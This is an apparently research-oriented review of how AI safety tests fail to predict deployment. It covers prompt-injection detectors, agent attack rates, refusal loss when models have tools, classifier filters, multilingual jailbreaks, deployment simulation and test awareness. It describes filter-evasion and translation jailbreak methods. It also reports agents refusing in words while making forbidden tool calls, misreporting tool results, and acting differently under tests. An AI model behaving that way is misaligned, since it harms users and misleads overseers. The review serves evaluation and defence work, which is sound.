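A developer chooses a threshold by running the detector on harmless prompts and finding the score that only, say, 5% of them exceed. That 5% false-alarm rate is specific to those prompts. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at 1.645. If harmless prompts from another source score one standard deviation higher on average, 26% of them will exceed it. If attacks from that source also score one standard deviation higher, the AUC will stay the same despite the increase in false alarms.

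Tehabsim and colleagues found increases of about this size. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested them on messages from real chatbot users. On ToxicChat, one set of these messages, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was used with. Setting the threshold on only 200 prompts could plausibly produce a rate of up to about 9% by chance, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these rates. On WildChat, a second set of real messages, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Thresholds transferred better between the two sets of real messages than from Dolly to either of them.

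Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered its false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat messages to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average detection rate across 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The detector had reached 96.5% only by blocking far more harmless messages than intended.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors in a similar way. At their thresholds, the detectors falsely flagged 1% of harmless prompts typed directly by users. The table shows their false alarm rates on other harmless text at the same thresholds.

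| Detector | Direct prompts | Documents | Prompts containing typical attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 1% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

A threshold can also become too strict. Biswas asked a general-purpose language model to act as a detector and set its threshold in the same way. On documents with hidden instructions that changed the format or language of the answer, the detector had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks, while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but the operator could not have known this from the direct prompts.

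A detector can have a high AUC and still catch almost nothing at a usable threshold. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. This can happen if the attacks score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but fall below the threshold, which the top 5% of harmless prompts exceed. On Llama 2, allowing a false-alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% raised detection of the same family from 11.4% to 100%. Detection rates for each attack family at a stated false-alarm rate are therefore more useful to an operator than an AUC.

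A detector's best threshold can change even when the dataset stays the same. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) chose thresholds between 0.20 and 0.65 in five rounds of cross-validation, with almost identical F1 scores. When Shire and Kim retrained their best detector with five random seeds, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Developers should therefore choose a new threshold each time they retrain a detector.

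### Scores are not probabilities

Many detectors output a score presented as the probability that an input is an attack. Such a score is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the inputs that score 0.1 are attacks. Biswas measured detectors' confidence on missed attacks as 1 minus the average score of those attacks. The result was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

This result could not have been lower than 0.97, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold. The thresholds had to be so low because the detectors gave nearly all harmless prompts, and many attacks, scores close to zero. An operator therefore cannot treat a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of attack.

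A low overall calibration error can hide poor scores on attacks. On one set of documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall error of 0.062, but its scores on attacks were on average 0.907 below the correct value of 1. Attacks made up only 7% of the set, so they had little effect on the overall figure. The 0.907 is not strictly a calibration error, since a detector that scored every input 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated on this set and still score the attacks 0.93 too low.

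Better calibration does not necessarily improve a detector's decisions. Shire and Kim rescaled their best detector's scores, which halved its calibration error but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. In one training run, the detector had given almost a third of the difficult harmless prompts an attack score above 0.9. No threshold both kept its F1 score at 0.95 or higher and blocked fewer than 10% of the public prompts.

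### What did transfer

Some results held up on new data. With the thresholds in the table above, Biswas's three detectors missed only 1% to 14% of the attacks in a separate set of jailbreaks, probably because the jailbreaks resembled the detectors' training data. However, the two Prompt Guard models flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in that set.

Detection also transferred well in a narrower task. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a model's system prompt. Each of four attack families was withheld from training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false alarms. The attacks all had the same goal, which may have made them easier to recognise. The harmless prompts were split at random between training and testing, so the absence of false alarms is weaker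 evidence of transfer than the detection rate.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 released detectors on two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, which contains instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. The rank correlation was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. For detection rates, the correlation was only 0.28 between the agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on each.

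PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score on BIPIA. The training data also included most of InjecAgent's attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. The detector from Horizon-Labs, which scored highest on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. It detected 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. The form of the training inputs therefore seems to matter more than whether they include the same attacks.

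A second model can sometimes recognise a detector's mistakes on an unseen dataset. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked it whether each of a detector's decisions was correct. This improved accuracy by 9 to 26 percentage points across three detectors, compared with always trusting the detector. The improvement may simply be because GPT-5.4 was better at recognising attacks than the smaller models it was checking. Cheaper checkers that produced probabilities could rank decisions by reliability, with AUCs of up to 0.78, but their average calibration error was at least 0.206, so they are more useful for choosing which decisions to review than for estimating how often a detector is wrong.

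### Unseen data and adaptive attackers

All these tests measure passive shift, in which the data changes but nobody is trying to defeat the detector. A random split tests whether the detector handles text from the sources it trained on. Leaving a dataset out of training tests how well it handles existing attacks and harmless text that somebody else collected. Measuring how hard the detector is to evade requires an adaptive attacker, who revises an attack after seeing how the detector responds.

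Passive tests are better suited to measuring false alarms than detection. A false-alarm rate measured on representative traffic is a fair estimate for deployment, at least until that traffic changes, because ordinary users don't try to set off the detector. Attackers reword their messages to evade it, which is why Liu describes detection rates from fixed attacks as upper bounds. A detector that performs as well on unseen datasets as in cross-validation could still be easy for a determined attacker to evade.

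## Different applications, tools and languages

Developers turn a tested model into a product by adding detectors, connecting it to outside text, giving it tools, limiting what those tools can do, and offering it in many languages. Each change can affect how often attacks succeed, how much harm a successful attack does, or both.

| What changes | Success rate | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text, such as emails and web pages | Can rise, because strangers can inject instructions | Can rise, because the user may be the victim |
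| Tools that act | Often rises, because models refuse less | Rises, because the model can send, delete or pay |
| Permissions | Falls if success means a completed action, though the model may try just as often | Falls |
| Filters | Falls for the harms they cover | Can fall, because attackers have to disguise the answers |
| Another language | Can rise or fall | Can fall if the answers are less coherent |

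Retrieved text can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, even if no attacker has tampered with the text. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web, and refusal rates fell on all four benchmarks of biased or harmful requests. Telling the models to behave safely only partly reversed the drop.

### Results by kind of agent

The 2026 prompt injection competition covered three kinds of agent. Tool-use agents worked with services such as email, shopping and finance. Coding agents edited software, and computer-use agents operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard.

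| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The intervals are narrow because participants made so many attempts, but don't account for the choice of scenarios. Eight other computer-use scenarios could have given a noticeably different rate. The computer-use figure also covers only the ten models that could process images. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because those scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, which may resemble the models' safety training data.

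They report that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which was attacked successfully in 1.1% of computer-use attempts and 0.6% of tool-use attempts. Their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception, with rates of 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use. For both models, a tool-use test would have understated the success rate against a computer-use agent by almost half.

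The most successful attacks also differed between settings. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate in each setting. Only one strategy was in the top three for more than one setting. A test built from the best attacks on coding agents would therefore probably miss some of the best attacks on computer-use agents. The rankings are approximate because a language model classified the attempts and one persistent participant could strongly influence a strategy's success rate.

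Participants could read the conversation and knew the target action, so they had more information than real attackers usually would. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as tool names or the identifier of a particular email. This advantage may have helped more in some settings than in others, so it could affect how the settings rank as well as the rates.

The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts on a coding agent. Against an agent with a graphical interface and extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios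 must have been much harder to attack than others. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, which suggests that the test had few scenarios.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, a more recent model, differed between two tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On a general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. Even if the tests were equivalent, these results would be compatible, because zero successes in 129 independent scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3%.

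### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Most refusal tests use chat, where a harmful answer is text that somebody still has to act on. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, found that models refused similar requests more often as chatbots than as agents. It was unclear whether the cause was the agent's instructions, the tools themselves or the command to use them.

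Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by giving eight open models the same AgentHarm requests in a series of conditions. The first was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt describing the model as an agent. In the third, they added the tools but told the model to reply in words. In the last, they told it to call a tool. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

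| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt had little consistent effect on refusals, but all eight models refused less often once the tools were visible. Between chat and the last condition, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's refusal rate in chat barely helped to predict the size of this fall, since Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B had almost equal rates in chat but fell by different amounts.

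The third condition contained a conflict, because the system prompt still included an instruction to call tools. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 39.5% to 55.1%, still far below its rate in chat. Scoring may also explain some of the difference, because an automated judge identified refusals in chat, while a program checked for the relevant tool calls in the other tests.

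The models could still recognise harm when they had tools. The researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal states, both in chat and with tools. With tools, however, the internal signal of harm had to be much stronger before a model refused. An automated attack also overcame refusals more often, and in fewer steps, when the model had tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over to tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with matching versions for chat and tool use. For each of five open models, they calculated

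(requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden tool call) / (requests refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (75% and 76%), but their failure rates were 52% and 23%. Command R 7B had the lowest failure rate, 10%, mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe, so a version that was better at using tools could be more dangerous even with the same safety training.

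In this study, only the tool prompts named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoided this by using identical prompts with and without tools. When given tools, the two models it tested also took forbidden actions on prompts they had refused in text.

An agent can refuse in words and take the forbidden action in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields, across 17,420 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's text refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The researchers judged text refusals only by the final message, so some models may have retrieved the data before refusing. A reviewer who read only that message would still have missed the retrieval.

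Claude's advantage in this test came largely from using tools less. With an ordinary system prompt, it made no forbidden calls in 80% of the attack runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Among runs in which a model called at least one tool, the share with no forbidden calls was only 11% to 24% across all six models. Every model was safest in employment and legal tasks. Claude's rate was 98% in employment tasks and 49% in managing computer infrastructure.

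### Permissions

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a software layer that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The layer did not measurably change how often models attempted those calls. The largest difference was 4.5 percentage points, but the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points. The share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data appearing in the reply fell for all six models, with drops ranging from 6 points for Claude to 31 points for GLM-4.7.

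Permissions therefore limited the damage but did not reduce how often the models attempted forbidden actions. A system prompt that told GPT-5.2 to check whether each action was authorised did reduce attempts, raising the share of runs without one from 31% to 73%. A company that plans to give an agent wider permissions needs to know how often it makes such attempts, because those that were previously blocked could then succeed and cause harm.

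### Filters around the model

A filter can stop a harmful exchange even if the model complies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It could update the filters by changing that list and generating new examples.

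Later tests showed that attackers could get round this design by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with filters that read each answer together with the request. To reduce computation, later versions used a lightweight first check to select suspicious exchanges for a more intensive one.

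Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Filter | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per million queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
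|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer together | 2 / 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system's lower vulnerability rate is encouraging but uncertain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they were not. The two designs' filters also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little.

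The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. The original 2025 system refused 3,800 requests per million in real traffic, while the final system flagged 500 per million in a month-long trial. But the researchers' own implementation of the earlier design refused only 730 per million, so the new architecture can't explain most of the reduction.

Participants in the bounty programme, which paid for successful attacks, found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme later found such jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

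Filters can also make a successful attack less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that disguised requests and answers, and to 49% under another. An attacker who evaded the filter this way might therefore get worse instructions, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

Those tests compare filters with one another but do not give a success rate for the unfiltered model. Anthropic has published a comparison with the unfiltered model for prompt injections against its browser agents, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

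| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 without any. Sonnet was more vulnerable than Haiku when neither had safeguards but less vulnerable when both did, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

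The success rate against a filtered product is

P(model complies) × P(filter misses the exchange, given that the model complies).

Suppose one attack makes the bare model comply with 60% of requests, but the product's filter catches 99% of the resulting exchanges, so the attack succeeds against the product 0.6% of the time. A second attack works on only 20% of requests but disguises the answers, and the filter catches only half of them, so it succeeds 10% of the time. The second attack is almost 17 times as successful against the product, even though it is only a third as successful against the bare model.

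Testing a product with its filters on does not reliably show how the model behaves without them. A filter may block harmful responses from a model that complies with nearly every request, and customers who use that model without the filter do not get that protection. Filters also cover only certain harms, so good results on questions about weapons do not show that the product handles questions about fraud safely.

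Products can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to blocking. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared four models' protective responses through a raw programming interface, a text interface and a voice interface. None of the 120 responses through the raw interface contained what the study calls "safety confirmation". Claude gave it in 22 of 30 responses through one of the remaining interfaces and 23 of 30 through the other.

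### Other languages

Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Attacks in an unfamiliar language can succeed more often if safety training did not cover that language, or less often if the model can't follow the instructions.

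In an earlier study, translating requests into Kiswahili was enough to get harmful responses from GPT-3.5 to 83% of them. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested the same requests on newer models in four languages with little training data. Only DeepSeek's rate of harmful responses exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

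Combining an attack with a change of language does not necessarily make it stronger. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) studied an attack that produced 80% to 90% compliance with general harmful requests. Using a language with less training data weakened the attack. According to the paper, this pilot study still needs a genuinely low-resource language and human grading.

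Models also differ in which language leaves them most vulnerable to attack. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured the success of translated attacks on eight open models, and the table shows results for four of them in four languages.

| Language | Olmo 32B | Llama 70B | Gemma 31B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 7.8% | 9.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Basque | 18.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
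| Bengali | 25.1% | 14.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Bosnian | 13.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Of these languages, Bengali was the weakest for Olmo and Llama but the strongest for Gemma and Qwen, so a developer can't use one model's results to choose a "hard" language for testing another. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested four leading models in US English and Mexican Spanish and found that even two widely used languages can give different results.

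Government AI institutes have run joint tests to develop common methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises by their international network: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the language tests. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. People judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and no language scored more than about 10 to 15% below English.

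Results were worse than those averages for jailbreaks and prompt injections, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

Automated judges can distort such comparisons because their errors vary by language. In this exercise, the judge's labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A ranking of languages based only on its labels could partly reflect these errors.

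*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the later exercise, which tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, far below those in the chat exercise. One agent did better in English but the other did not, and there was no consistent pattern across languages.

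The low pass rates do not measure security alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. The models and tasks also differed from those in the chat exercise, so the fall in pass rates is much weaker evidence than the matched comparisons of chat and tools.

With 156 tasks and one run of each, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Translation also introduced errors, because names or settings translated in the task sometimes no longer matched those in the tool. An agent could therefore fail in one language because of a mismatch, even if its safety training worked equally well in all nine.

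## Test prompts compared with real use

Even if a test uses the same product and language as real customers, its prompts may differ greatly from theirs. Kaur measured this difference by comparing two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure counted shared words, with more weight on rare ones. The other used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists.

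The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 by shared words and 0.055 by meaning. Some of this difference is expected because prompts about a single theme resemble one another more than they resemble the mixture of things people ask a chatbot.

Kaur also measured distances between whole collections. One measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, treats each collection as a cloud of points and calculates how far the points in one cloud would have to move, on average, to match the other. When the points lie on a line, the method sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. For example, pairing 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 4 and 6 gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 2. Each prompt has hundreds of values, so the method projects the clouds onto many randomly chosen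 lines and averages the resulting distances.

The benchmarks were at distances of 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together do not represent deployment. But if two sets of harmful requests can be as far from each other as from ordinary traffic, we can't tell from a distance of this size how misleading a benchmark's failure rate would be.

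The comparison also covers only ordinary traffic. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

For ordinary use, developers can avoid artificial prompts by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

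1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
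4. Fix the instructions for an automated judge and count how often each kind of failure occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and false claims about what a tool had returned. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, API use, and conversations with attached files.

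The forecast for hateful content shows how the numbers fit together. GPT-5.2 had produced such content in 17.9 of every 100,000 replies. Replaying its conversations with GPT-5.2 itself gave a rate of 14.3, and replaying them with GPT-5.4 gave 25.1. The researchers therefore expected the rate to rise, and forecast 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rate after release was 39.0, so they were right about the direction but too low by a factor of

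39.0 / 25.1 ≈ 1.6.

An estimate that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been too low by a factor of 2.2. The table compares the two approaches for six categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and each error is the larger rate divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Error of forecast | Error of reusing old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
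| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, which means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the releases studied was a factor of 1.5, but that the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

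### How good the forecasts were

When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had previously made models misbehave, was right 54% of the time.

These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the existing test. All 13 cases involve disallowed content, and only four come from GPT-5.4. The other nine are from earlier releases, for which the researchers ran the simulation after the fact. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all of them. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the existing test found no failures in either the old or the new model and so could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine out of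 ten and the existing test in seven.

Choosing only the large changes also requires information a developer doesn't have before release. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 and the existing test in 16.

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These became the main forecasts, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The researchers later corrected two errors in the baselines that had both favoured the simulation. The table shows how many categories each version forecast better than the two alternatives. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither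 method were really better.

| Version of the forecasts | Better than reusing the old rate | p | Better than the existing test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation was never clearly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match GPT-5.2's. Many of the rates were close, and in those categories the simulation's bias caused more error than ignoring the new model did. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could reasonably use it as a warning of large changes, while treating a small predicted change as no better than a guess.

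To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. If it had copied the product's conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, changes in what users asked mattered less than these flaws, which better engineering could reduce. That may not hold when a new model comes with features that change how people use it.

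There is less evidence that the search for new kinds of misbehaviour works. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The researchers found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Assuming that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, they concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

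OpenAI has since published forecasts for later models, but they have been difficult to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, before counting other safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported no significant difference in harassment when OpenAI simulated both models. Most of the apparent drop therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI ran or scored the simulation. The company acknowledges that these changes made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

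### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Files and websites may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

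To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. These additions raised the figure to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

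They had adjusted the simulator's instructions over several rounds to fool this judge, so the result does not show that every model would be fooled. With a newer model as judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, one forecast of this kind has held up. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored employees' use of the model.

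### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

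This is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but usually not to detect a modest change between two releases. Outsiders normally can't see a model's private reasoning. When the judge couldn't read it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with their predecessors, so WildChat could be a worse guide to another company's products.

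### When a model recognises a test

Realistic prompts also matter because a model may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If this belief changes how the model behaves, its test results may not apply to real use, even if the test requests are representative.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the requests it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, the measured failure rate will be about 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the failure rate in deployment will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would only make the 0.11% estimate more precise.

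*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's recognition of testing across tests, simulation and real use. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use. A monitor also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any mention of how somebody would grade or monitor it.

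| Setting | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

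By all three measures, the simulation was much closer to real use than the alignment tests. The classifier often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, so the near-perfect scores for traditional tests are less alarming than they look. Being able to identify a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. The 26.80% rate for scheming comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half the samples. In most of the other scheming tests, the rate was below 1%.

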